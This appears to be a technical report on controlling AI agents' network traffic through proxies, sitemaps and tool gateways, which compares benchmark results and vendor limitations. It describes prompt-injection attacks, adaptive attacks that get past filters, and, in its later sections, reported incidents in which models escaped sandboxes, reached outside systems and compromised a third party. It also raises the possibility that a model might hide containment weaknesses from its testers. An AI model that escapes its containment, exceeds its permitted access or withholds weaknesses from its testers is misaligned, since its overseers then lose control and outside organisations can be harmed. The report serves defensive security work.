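CELLMATE tests its defence with WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent works on copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. WASP has only 21 attack goals, and its planted instructions no longer often fool good models. When CELLMATE reran the benchmark without a defence, attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against one OpenAI model and less than 7% of the time against the other models tested. A defence could therefore look effective on WASP merely because the model ignored the attack.

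The designers therefore assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote a script to attempt the harmful steps directly for each of the 12 GitLab goals, which included deleting a project and giving an outsider access to it. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

This is a cleaner test of enforcement than one that depends on how easily a model is misled. But all 12 goals needed an operation that the policies did not allow, so enforcement could fail only if the software or the sitemap contained a mistake. The designers left out the Reddit goals, most of which involve posting harmful text in an ordinary comment, and they acknowledge that CELLMATE doesn't check the content of permitted comments.

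Zingrillo and colleagues ran a more informative comparison. In COBRA, a language model writes a plan with all its branches before the agent reads any web page, and proxies then hold the agent's requests to that plan. The team reused CELLMATE's proxy and its sitemaps on all 21 WASP attacks, first with a list of permitted hosts only and then with the sitemaps:

| What the attack requires | Attacks | Host list only | With sitemaps |
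|---|---|---|---|
| A request to another host | 5 | all blocked | all blocked |
| A forbidden operation on the permitted host | 14 | none blocked | all blocked |
| Harmful text in a permitted request | 2 | outside the rules | outside the rules |

Fourteen of the 21 attacks stayed on the permitted host, where an egress allowlist can't stop them. One of these is almost exactly the GitLab case, in which the user asks for a comment on an issue and the planted text is meant to make the agent add a deploy key. All the legitimate tasks still worked. Twenty-one attacks on two websites are too few to estimate how common each type is elsewhere, but the comparison isolates the sitemap's contribution.

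Zingrillo and colleagues found a similar remainder when they tested COBRA on 1,223 attacks by dishonest tool servers. The proxy blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed the tool or its arguments. In the other 13, the agent sent exactly the call that the user wanted and the server did something harmful with it, so no rule about the call can separate those cases from harmless ones.

CELLMATE added a modest delay. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it. The time rose by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300, the latter adding about a fifth of a second per visit.

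Choosing the right policies was less reliable than enforcing them. The designers tested three language models on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software-hosting sites. In each category, each model selected exactly the right set of policies at least 94% of the time. In 32 shopping cases that also required filling in values such as a spending limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors left out a permission, which would only have stopped the task. Others granted too much, for example when a model treated optional settings as part of creating a repository. The designers had rewritten the tasks to be clear and specific, so vaguer requests would probably produce more errors. The user's confirmation is the only check on such mistakes, and it helps only if the user reads the list.

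### Who writes the sitemap

The CELLMATE paper proposes that each website's developers write and publish its sitemap, and compares the effort to writing API documentation. That is a lot to ask of a service owner who will not change anything for a customer. Zingrillo and colleagues add that some owners earn money from advertisements that people see, and so may not want agents at all.

If the owner doesn't help, the customer or a third party has to write the sitemap. CELLMATE suggests company administrators, or maintainers like those behind EasyList, a shared list of filters for ad blockers. The paper's GitLab sitemap was written by hand and covers 51 operations, which could be identified because GitLab's source code is public and ties each address to the code that handles it. For a closed service, an outsider would have to work out the same information from documentation or observed traffic,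 and keep it up to date as the service changed.

Zingrillo and colleagues tried to automate the job with a program called MESA, which follows a site's links, records its forms and has a language model propose a sitemap. Without human corrections, the sitemap contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit. An operator who relied on this sitemap would block the agent from finishing more than a quarter of these tasks. The test measured only whether the sitemap listed the operations that legitimate tasks needed, not whether its descriptions were correct. A wrong description is more dangerous than a missing one, because a user may approve a harmful operation that the sitemap describes as harmless.

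*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of systems whose safety depends on many separately written entries all being correct. If each of 51 entries had a 99% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, the chance of having no errors would be 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a list can be weak even when each entry is very likely to be correct.

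The amount of work depends greatly on the agent's job. The operator of the GitLab agent has to describe only two requests, which takes an afternoon with the documentation. An agent that shops on any website its user names would need a sitemap for every site, and in practice most sites would get only a host list.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a layer between the agent and the browser that needs no sitemap. For each button or link, a language model sees only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it, and decides whether the task requires it. The layer then hides or disables the elements that aren't required. In the main tests, it cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The layer changes the page before the agent sees it, so the operator has to control the connection between the agent and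 its browser. It therefore can't be used with closed products or run on a device farther along the network path.

### Harms that cross the network and harms that do not

Coding agents can do a lot of damage without sending a network request. The tests in *AgentBouncer* include both this kind of damage and harm done through network requests. The system it describes intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a connection. It holds each call while deciding whether to allow it, so a refused action never takes effect. It permits network connections only within the agent's own environment and to the system's proxy, so the proxy mediates all outside traffic.

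A fixed profile of 60 permissions settles about 97% of the decisions, and stored results of earlier decisions settle most of the rest. A language model judges whether each remaining action is necessary for the task and safe. On average, it judged about 8 of roughly 28,000 decisions per task, an even smaller share than Brex's CrabTrap sent to its judge.

*AgentBouncer* took its attacks from *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 25 risky scenarios for coding agents. It dropped eight that were not real attacks and made five variants of each of the other 17. It then delivered each of these 85 attacks in four ways: through instructions in the task description, through a tool that did more than advertised, through a harmful script already on the machine, and through project code that ran with the tests. It combined each of the resulting 340 attacks with a genuine programming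 task so that it could also measure whether the agent finished its work.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer with fixed rules only | 0% | 8.24% |
| AgentSentinel, which reacts after an event | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| Llama Guard, which judges each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |

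With AgentBouncer, the agent completed about one more task in 85, which is probably due to chance. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, an increase of 79%, and cost about a third of a cent more, an increase of 38%. Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks, but only because it refused most of what the agent tried to do. Without its language model, AgentBouncer blocked every attack, but only because it also blocked nearly all the work. A fixed list suits an agent with a narrow job better than an agent that repairs arbitrary software.

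Of the 340 attacks, 100 used the network, for example to download harmful code or send data to an outside server. The other 240 were mainly local harms, such as deleting system files, overwriting stored passwords or stopping other programs. A proxy that blocked all 100 network attacks and none of the others would still have left about 71% of the total unblocked. That share reflects how the benchmark's designers chose their categories, not how often each harm happens in practice. An operator has to contain the local harms by other means, such as running the agent in a disposable environment that holds nothing valuable.

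A tool gateway would also miss many of them. In one test, a tool checked a proposed code change, as described, but also tried to delete a system file. The agent's call to the tool was ordinary. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent then completed its task.

For attacks that cross the network, the tests support reading the whole request. AgentSentinel could detect that a program had opened a connection but could not read the web address or the content, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of the 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer, whose proxy decrypts TLS, made that mistake in 2. The two systems differ in other ways, so the extra information may not explain the entire difference. In one leak test, AgentBouncer usually allowed a program to read a configuration file, which is harmless by itself, but blocked every attempt to post the contents to an unrelated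 server.

AgentSentinel stops a program after detecting a harmful event, and in 24 of the tested attacks the full damage had already occurred by then.

Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer were steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one category, where 5 of 20 attacks succeeded, the language model could detect that a program was trying to write to a start-up file but not what it would write. The semantic gap exists inside the machine as well as on the network. The study used a single agent program and a fixed set of attacks not adapted to AgentBouncer, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 10.59% of the time.

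### When a simple filter gets a perfect score

In October 2025, another group of researchers tested two filters at the boundary between an agent and its tools, where a tool gateway operates. Each filter is a language model with a fixed prompt. The Minimizer removes from the agent's call any private information the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer rewrites the tool's reply to leave out any instructions aimed at the agent. The Sanitizer provides most of the protection against prompt injection, and *No More, No Less* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a command line, runs it without the Minimizer by default.

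The filters cut the attack success rate to zero or close to it on four public benchmarks. On one of them, τ-bench, whose tasks are long and fairly realistic, the Sanitizer lowered the rate from 56% to 0%, and the agent completed 64% of its tasks under attack instead of 47%. More elaborate defences had done no better, and some had made the agent much less useful.

The researchers took this mainly as evidence that the benchmarks were too easy, and they found faults in them. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to those an agent was about to use, even if the agent had not chosen them, and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The benchmark also gave full marks for useful work to an agent that simply called every available tool. In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrote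 information the task required, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the planted text.

They then attacked the Sanitizer harder, using AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat program Slack. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded. Planted text disguised as harmless background information raised the total success rate to 12.5%. Finally, they gave a language model a description of the defence and ten rounds to improve its attacks, which raised the total to 30%. A rival filter, PromptArmor, ended at 75.5%. The Sanitizer did clearly better, but an operator who had seen only the first result would have expected no successful attacks.

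*AutoDojo* (2026) suggests that adaptive attacks weaken filters that judge content more than they weaken rules about which tool calls are permitted. This benchmark uses a language model to refine attacks against each defence. Its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against undefended agents, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier method. The success rate rose from 5.7% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which tries to remove planted instructions from data, but only from 5.1% to 7.7% against Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make.

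*AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) tests defences on 60 more realistic, open-ended tasks, in which outside material sometimes contains instructions that the agent ought to follow. A filter that removes every instruction would prevent the agent from completing such a task correctly. Nearly all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

### Errors in counting

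The score itself can also be wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined one prompt-injection benchmark and its software and found four faults, none of which produced an obviously strange result:

- The software never delivered 39 of the 43 planted texts to the agent, but counted all 43 as attacks.
- It recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it.
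- It blamed the defence when a task failed because a file was missing or because the model could not use tools.
- It kept only percentages, so nobody could check the individual runs.

The second fault had the largest measured effect. Many legitimate tasks needed the same database or mail tool as the attack, so scoring by tool name counted an agent as compromised even if it ignored the planted text and did its job. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs by tool name and by the tool's arguments, which show, for instance, where a message went. The attack success rate was 21.7% by name and 1.2% by arguments, which meant that scoring by name had misclassified 53 runs.

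A scorer that looks only at tool names also cannot detect the errors of a gateway that does the same.

One small open model had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. With Shaw's corrected software, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, even though the model had read the planted text in 41 of them. The attacks were subtle and not adapted to the model, and Shaw warns against concluding that the model is safe. Forty-three attacks are also too few for fine comparisons, since even when one defence let none through, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate ran up to 8.2%. A language model that judged each call stopped no additional attacks on the strongest model but raised the share of legitimate tasks that failed from 7.7% to 11.5%.

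Shaw studied a single benchmark with five simulated tools, so how widespread these faults are remains unknown, but the other studies can be checked for them. *AgentBouncer* does fairly well on this check because it looked for effects such as a changed file or a request that arrived at the attacker's server, and because nearly every attack worked when there was no defence. CELLMATE's scripts performed the harmful steps themselves, so its tests did not depend on planted text arriving.

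### Traffic that never reaches the enforcement point

In these experiments, the researchers controlled how the agent's traffic flowed and generally routed it through the enforcement point they were testing. A company cannot assume that its agents' traffic will take such a route. Its coverage gap is the share of relevant traffic or actions that never reach the enforcement point, or that the enforcement point cannot read or interpret. No benchmark can measure that share for a particular company.

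The test results hint at how such gaps arise. CELLMATE has no general way to interpret WebSockets, long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates, often with their own message formats. Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA against 51 attacks on agents that operate a whole desktop. Only 21 attempted a forbidden web request. The HTTP proxy blocked all of these, and all succeeded without it. The other 30 used channels that the proxy does not inspect, such as the protocol for sending email. COBRA stopped those too, but by holding the agent to its plan, which requires control of the agent's software.

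The effect of a gap is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of attacks that pass through the enforcement point, *a*₁ the success rate of those attacks, and *a*₀ the success rate of the rest. The overall rate is

*a* = *c* · *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) · *a*₀

With AgentBouncer's figures, *a*₁ is 10.6% and *a*₀ is 99.4%. The overall rate is 10.6% if every attack passes through the enforcement point, 19.5% if 90% do, and 55% if half do. At 90% coverage, a perfect enforcement point would still leave a rate of about 10%, so sending the remaining attacks through it would reduce the rate about as much as perfecting the rules. The formula underestimates the overall rate if attackers can find out which routes are open, because they will then use those routes more often.

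A company would have to measure *c* on its own network. It would need to count the agents its employees run, including those on unmanaged laptops and in the agent makers' clouds, and check which of the agents' connections pass through the proxy in a form the proxy can read.

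## Gaps that makers and operators of agent controls report

A company can start to estimate its coverage gap from the documentation of the controls it uses, because makers often state which traffic their products leave out. Operators and AI laboratories add further gaps when they describe their own systems and report incidents. These accounts give little idea of how often each gap matters, and a maker can list only the gaps it knows about. The reported gaps fall into six classes, according to where they arise:

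| Where the gap arises | Example for the GitLab agent | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic that never reaches the enforcement point | A program on the agent's machine ignores the proxy setting | Block every other way out |
| Tools that run elsewhere or as another process | A tool server makes its own connections | Give each tool server its own network rules |
| Permitted destinations that pass data on | A public website on the allowlist republishes what it receives | Permit narrower addresses, or use an internal copy |
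| Permitted services that act further | A comment on GitLab starts an automated job | Limit what the job itself may do |
| Unmanaged machines and accounts | An employee runs a personal agent on a home laptop | Check requests at the service |
| Controls that are off or fail open | An administrator turns off the filter to fix a failed installation | Refuse to run the agent without the control, and test it |

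### Traffic that never reaches the enforcement point

Developers often put a destination check inside the function their agent normally uses to send web requests. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, points out that this check helps only when a call uses that function. In Imam's example, an invoice agent needs two services, one for vendors and one for finance, but a document may contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a newly added library may contact an address the developer did not expect.

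Microsoft offers an outbound policy for agents hosted on its Foundry platform. The operator attaches the policy to the agent's definition instead of writing it into the agent's code. The policy consists of an ordered list of rules for host names and a default action for everything else. In Audit mode the operator can see which destinations the agent contacts, and in Enforced mode the platform blocks the forbidden ones. Microsoft released this as a preview in September 2026 and does not intend it for production use. Foundry separately allows the connections it needs, so a policy that refuses everything by default still lets some traffic out.

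Microsoft makes a similar exception in its SRE Agent, which has three network modes. Unrestricted mode lets the agent reach any address on the internet. Limited mode uses an allowlist of web addresses, which may contain wildcards. Azure VNet mode sends outgoing traffic, except the platform's, through the customer's virtual network, where the customer's firewall and DNS rules apply. Because of that exception, no customer can claim complete mediation, but it is tolerable for an operator who mainly wants to stop stray libraries and planted links, since those usually lead to other hosts.

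A hosted agent may also have more than one route out by design. Microsoft says that a hosted agent on Foundry runs in a small virtual machine and sends its own traffic directly through that machine's network interface, while its tool calls go through a separate data proxy. An operator who tested only the direct route could conclude that the rules worked without having tested them on any tool calls.

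An article published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a simple way to close the other routes for an OpenClaw agent. The web server NGINX handles the agent's incoming and outgoing requests. Packet rules, which are optional in Brex's CrabTrap, drop all other outgoing traffic. The article demonstrates the design on a single-node cluster, with an example configuration that allows only two websites. It does not report any attempts to break out.

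According to Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access*, a customer who wants hosted agents inside a private virtual network must choose this when creating the Foundry account. A company that started with an open trial account would therefore need a new account to route its agents' traffic through its own network this way. The registry that stores the agents' software images must also stay reachable over its public address.

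### Tools that run elsewhere or as another process

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a coding agent that works in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A firewall limits its internet access by default. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then notice a missing allowlist entry or a suspicious connection.

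GitHub lists three limitations of its agent firewall. The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and not to MCP servers or processes started in the steps that set up the agent's environment. It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it. GitHub says the firewall protects against common scenarios but "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

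Because of the first limitation, the firewall can block a shell command from connecting to a host but never examine the same connection from an MCP server. A team may therefore widen the agent's network access by giving it a new tool, without changing the allowlist. Set-up steps are probably a smaller risk, since people write them before the agent reads anything from strangers, but they often install software that may make unplanned connections.

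Wirken, an open-source gateway that connects agents to messaging programs such as Signal and Slack, has almost the same exception. Its designers assume that an attacker can turn any agent against its owner. Wirken runs the agent's shell commands in a temporary container with no network access, which is stricter than an allowlist. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Wirken* that MCP servers running as child processes make their own outgoing connections, and so does the program that contacts the language model.

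Both makers have left the same gap, probably for a practical reason. A maker can easily isolate a command that its own software starts, and many commands don't need network access. A tool server is a separate program, often written by another developer, and it usually exists to reach an outside service. Blocking all its network access would break it, so somebody has to write rules for each server.

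The rules can be short. For example, a GitLab tool server that runs on the company's machine probably needs to reach only GitLab, so the operator can put it in its own container with an allowlist of one host. A shared allowlist for all the tools would be weaker, because each tool could reach every destination that any of them needed. If a tool server runs on another company's machines, the operator controls only the calls sent to it and the credentials it receives.

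The three controls compare as follows:

| | GitHub's firewall for Copilot | Microsoft's outbound policy for hosted agents | Wirken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Allowlist of domains and web addresses | Rules on host names | No network access for shell commands |
| Stated exceptions | MCP servers, set-up steps, anything outside GitHub Actions | Connections that Foundry needs | MCP servers, the model client |
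| Weaker setting | Firewall disabled | Audit mode | Sandbox off |

### Permitted destinations that pass data on

An egress allowlist lets an agent send anything to a permitted host. Copilot's recommended allowlist, which GitHub turns on by default, covers common package repositories for operating systems, registries for a dozen programming languages, container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts from which one tool downloads web browsers. A coding agent needs many of these hosts to install software, but the public can publish on some of them, so the agent may fetch a stranger's text or code. If the agent has credentials to publish on a permitted host, it can also send data out through that host.

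An agent can leak confidential data in the queries it sends to a permitted site, even if the site only answers questions. The CNCF demonstration, for example, permits the search engine DuckDuckGo. If an agent searches for a phrase from a confidential issue, it discloses that phrase to DuckDuckGo, and the proxy would log the request as permitted.

Narrower rules help where one host serves many customers. In GitHub's firewall, a domain rule also covers all subdomains, while a URL rule covers one host and only the paths below the given one. An operator can therefore permit one project on a package server without permitting the others. However, the URL rule does not distinguish between HTTP methods. For the GitLab agent, a rule for `/projects/5/issues/` would exclude the path for deploy keys, but it would permit both reading and deleting issues.

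For software packages, an internal copy like the one Reflection used to train Beam is a stronger remedy, because the agent then has no connection to the public registry that it could use to publish something. Companies can't copy every useful website, and copying a search engine is impractical, so the operator has to decide which data the agent may hold when it uses them.

### Permitted services that act further on the agent's behalf

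Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid*, a November 2026 announcement of a product for securing agents' traffic, describes an agent that prepares a briefing about a customer. The agent consults a language model, delegates research to another agent, calls an MCP tool, queries a cloud service, retrieves customer records from a web application and searches the internet. Several of these services may call others, but a forward proxy beside the first agent checks only the requests that agent sends.

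On GitLab, the company may have set up automated jobs that run when somebody comments or changes code. Each job has its own credentials and network access. When the proxy allows an agent's comment, the job it triggers then does things that no rule for the agent covers. As with the quick actions that close issues, the service takes a further action in response to a permitted request, but here that action may happen minutes later on a different machine.

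The remedy is to restrict each later step where it runs. The operator can give the automated job narrow credentials, require a person to approve jobs that an agent starts, or place a second enforcement point in front of the job's traffic. If one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive no more permission than the first had, as *Mandato* requires. These measures all depend on someone knowing that the later step exists, which a proxy's log doesn't show.

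Delegation also makes permissions harder to withdraw. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, collected tests that practitioners had suggested for agents on Microsoft Foundry. In one, the tester revokes a parent agent's access while a child agent still has a tool call waiting, and checks that nothing unauthorised happens. Wiggers built a small insurance-style claims agent and five drills to run against it. Each check reports a pass, a failure or a gap, and names who is responsible for enforcing it. The labels matter because a pass can depend on code that the customer wrote, which the next agent on the same platform may not have.

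### Agents on unmanaged machines and accounts

An employee can install an agent at home and connect it to a company service with a personal token, without ever using the company's network. Maxim AI, which sells a tool gateway called Bifrost, calls tool servers that a company does not know about "shadow MCP". It acknowledges that a gateway "only governs the traffic that is configured to flow through it", and that employees rarely send their personal tools' traffic through one. Maxim AI profits when customers worry about unknown tool servers, but here it describes a limit of its own product, which makes the statement more credible.

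Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the share of agent activity that passes through a gateway. A survey of security managers would not easily produce one, because they can answer only for the agents they know about. Suppose a company knows of 100 agents and sends 90 through its gateway. Its manager would report 90% coverage, but if employees run another 50 agents that bypass the gateway without the manager's knowledge, the true figure is 60%. Gateway vendors are the most likely sponsors of such surveys and have a reason to publish alarming results, so it helps to check who paid for a survey, who answered it, and whether they counted requests or guessed.

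A company that runs its own copy of a service, such as GitLab, can better measure the proxy's coverage of that service by comparing the service's log with the proxy's. If GitLab logs 10,000 requests made with agents' tokens in a week and the proxy forwarded 8,500 of them, coverage is 85%, and the company can investigate the tokens used for the other 1,500. The comparison misses agents that use an employee's ordinary token.

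A reverse proxy in front of the service can fix this by refusing an agent's token when the request does not come through the approved forward proxy. On a public website, a customer needs tokens with narrow permissions or a limit on the addresses from which a token works. Without either, the customer depends on employees following the rules.

### Controls that are off or fail open

GitHub warns that disabling Copilot's firewall lets the agent connect to any host. At first, each repository's administrators configured the firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* introduced settings that let an organisation turn the firewall on for all its repositories and stop administrators from adding their own allowlist entries. But the default still leaves these choices to each repository's administrators, so an organisation gets no added protection unless it changes the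 settings.

Microsoft's outbound policy is also easy to misread. Imam's sample file does not block unknown destinations, because its setting for outgoing traffic is "Audit". Somebody who skimmed the file might think it did, because the overall mode is "Blocking" and the default action is "Deny". Imam starts in Audit mode to learn what the agent needs before enforcing anything, and recommends testing a deliberately forbidden call as well as a permitted one, because permitted calls succeed whether or not enforcement is on.

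Leaving out a setting can disable a control. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes how an operator attaches filters for harmful text by naming a policy in the agent's definition. If the definition has no section for the policy, the agent runs without a filter, but if the section is there and names no policy, the platform applies a default one. The outbound rules in Imam's walkthrough are part of the same type of policy, so an operator who forgot the section would presumably lose them too.

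The Wirken gateway refuses to run shell commands if its sandbox is unavailable, although its other features keep working. An operator can turn the sandbox off, and commands then run without a container after a warning at start-up. Wirken's prompt-injection detection marks suspicious input but lets it through. The gateway prompts for approval the first time an agent tries to change something, then saves the answer. In a shared channel, one person's approval covers everyone who writes there until it expires.

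If a control fails closed, an outage in it stops every agent behind it. People under pressure to restore work may then turn the control off. An operator can make this less likely by running a spare proxy and letting only a few people change the setting.

A control can also be missing when people believe it is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

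Anthropic found this out by searching its transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 but missed a set that also had internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident only after finding that set in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Before each run, a program inside the test environment could have tried to reach an outside address and stopped the run if it connected. This check would take almost no effort compared with reviewing 9.2 million transcripts, though it would not detect a connection that opens later.

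In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately enabled internet access as standard in its security tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

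Misconfiguration was also the main problem Anthropic reported with its own sandboxes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of the company's recent internal evaluations. Among those run in its own sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

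A boundary can also fail when it is switched on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models in internal security tests circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. An operator with a less capable agent should probably worry about configuration first, but correct configuration is not enough to contain a strong model that is trying to get out.

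### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions on its access to online systems, with minimal real-world effect in the cases found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, disclosed that a research model had gained internet access outside its intended limits.

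*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. It had already cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its systems by September, according to Fortune (2026). It had also added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, the system blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The check sits where a tool gateway would, but like any filter that judges content, it can miss things.

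OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Continual testing helps because a change to any machine inside the boundary can make it fail. However, the models can miss weaknesses, and a model could deliberately leave a weakness out of its report to keep it for its own use.

OpenAI also built a central way to halt its models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Earlier in the autumn, Fortune had described a slower arrangement, in which new monitoring tools were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if staff could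 not resolve the alert in that time.

A halt limits how long an agent can misbehave, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. An agent that sends one request a second completes 35 requests in 35 seconds, and deleting a GitLab project takes only one request. The time before someone orders the halt adds to those 35 seconds. For irreversible actions, the operator still needs a check that runs before the request leaves, with the halt as a backup for whatever that check misses.

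Cutting the connection is the most reliable of these changes, but it is also the one ordinary operators can use least often. A laboratory can train or test a model offline, but the GitLab agent is useless without GitLab. The operator can still partly isolate the agent by running its code in an environment with no network and letting only the comment tool reach GitLab.

### The gateway as a target

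A company that hosts tool servers for others is a valuable target, as is a proxy that holds many keys. Smithery, for example, builds MCP servers from developers' code and runs them on shared infrastructure. According to CData's *How Secure Is Your MCP Gateway?*, a missing check in Smithery's build process let a researcher obtain credentials from the build system. CData is a software vendor with an interest in this market, and Smithery's service is a host, not a gateway. But the case shows that a developer whose own server is sound can still depend on credentials that the host keeps for everyone.

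OpenAI's 2026 incident is a closer example of the risk from shared services inside a company's own network. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by removing shared services that might be vulnerable, reducing permanent privileges and separating riskier workloads from the internet. It also strengthened its network controls so that an attacker or model that compromises one workload or supporting service does not automatically get wider network access. OpenAI reviewed each workload before letting it resume, and kept some paused until it could move them to environments that met the new requirements.

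A tool gateway is a supporting service of this kind. Every agent can send it data, it parses messages that an attacker may have shaped, and it usually has network access that the agents lack. The NGINX proxy in the CNCF design handles traffic in both directions, so a flaw in it could expose both. According to the article, the proxy is one more component the operator has to secure and monitor.

Two of Wirken's stated limits weaken the gateway itself. The connectors for the messaging programs run as separate processes, each with only its own credentials, but the agents share the gateway's memory space. An attacker who exploited a flaw to run code through an agent might therefore reach the gateway directly, without sending it a request. Wirken also writes every action to a signed log before carrying it out. Each entry depends on the one before, so a later change shows up as an error. This protection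 depends on keeping the key on another machine, because an attacker who runs as the same user and can rewrite both the log and the key can evade the check. Deleting the data directory also destroys the log.

To guard against these weaknesses, the operator can run the gateway on a separate machine from the agents and copy its log to a third location as entries arrive. Each token in the gateway should have the narrowest permissions the service offers, because anyone who steals a token can do whatever it allows. The gateway also needs its own egress allowlist, enforced by another device. If the GitLab gateway can reach only GitLab and the log server, an attacker who takes it over can still misuse the GitLab token from there but will have more trouble sending it elsewhere.

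## Measurements of middleboxes in deployed networks

Companies ran firewalls and web proxies for decades before they had agents to control. Researchers measured how those devices worked in practice by surveying network staff, collecting firewall rules and sending test traffic through working networks. Much of that equipment is now obsolete, so its exact failure rates are a poor guide to a gateway built in 2026. The findings most likely to last concern the people who configure a middlebox and its position on the path, since an agent gateway shares both with older devices.

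### What middleboxes cost to run

*Making Middleboxes Someone Else's Problem* (Sherry, Hasan and colleagues, 2012) surveyed administrators at 57 enterprise networks and found that middleboxes were about as common as routers. The average network with fewer than 1,000 computers had about 10 middleboxes and 7 routers, and the average network with more than 100,000 had 1,946 middleboxes and 2,850 routers.

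Every network in the largest class had spent more than a million dollars on middlebox hardware over five years. The median small network had spent between $5,000 and $50,000. Even networks with only tens of middleboxes typically had 6 to 25 people managing them, though those people probably managed the rest of the network too. The average network bought from about five vendors, and staff had to learn each vendor's tools.

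Sherry and colleagues also asked administrators what most often made the devices fail. The table shows the share of administrators who named each cause as the most common, not the share of failures each cause produced.

| Device | Misconfiguration | Overload | Physical or electrical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 67.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Proxies | 63.2% | 15.7% | 21.1% |
| Intrusion detection systems | 54.5% | 11.4% | 34% |

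These estimates come mostly from members of one network operators' group, and the sample leaves out very small businesses. The hardware costs don't apply to agent gateways, which are mostly software. Misconfiguration is probably still a problem, because people have to write the rules, and rules about tool calls and arguments are more detailed than rules about addresses.

Sherry and colleagues proposed moving middleboxes to a cloud provider, which would handle upgrades, spare capacity and broken hardware. In a case study of one large company, sending traffic through the cloud added an average delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The company would still have to write its own policy, so the proposal would only partly remove the most common cause of failure.

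A cloud service also lacks an advantage of an on-site middlebox, which can sit at a point that all traffic has to cross. The service receives only the traffic that another device redirects to it. The same limit applies when a company rents an agent gateway. The vendor can replace a failed server, but it can't correct a rule that permits too much or inspect a request that never arrives.

### Errors in firewall rules

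*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) checked 84 firewall rule sets for 36 configuration errors. Companies were using the rule sets between 2003 and 2005, 54 of them on Check Point firewalls and 30 on Cisco firewalls. Each error violates general security guidelines, whatever the company's own policy is.

Some services are risky only when a rule is too broad. Outsiders have to reach a company's web servers, for instance, but few companies have hundreds of them, so Wool counted an error when a rule let outside web traffic reach more than 256 addresses. Each error counted once per firewall, however many rules contained it.

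Serious errors were common:

- More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 internal addresses send email straight to the outside.
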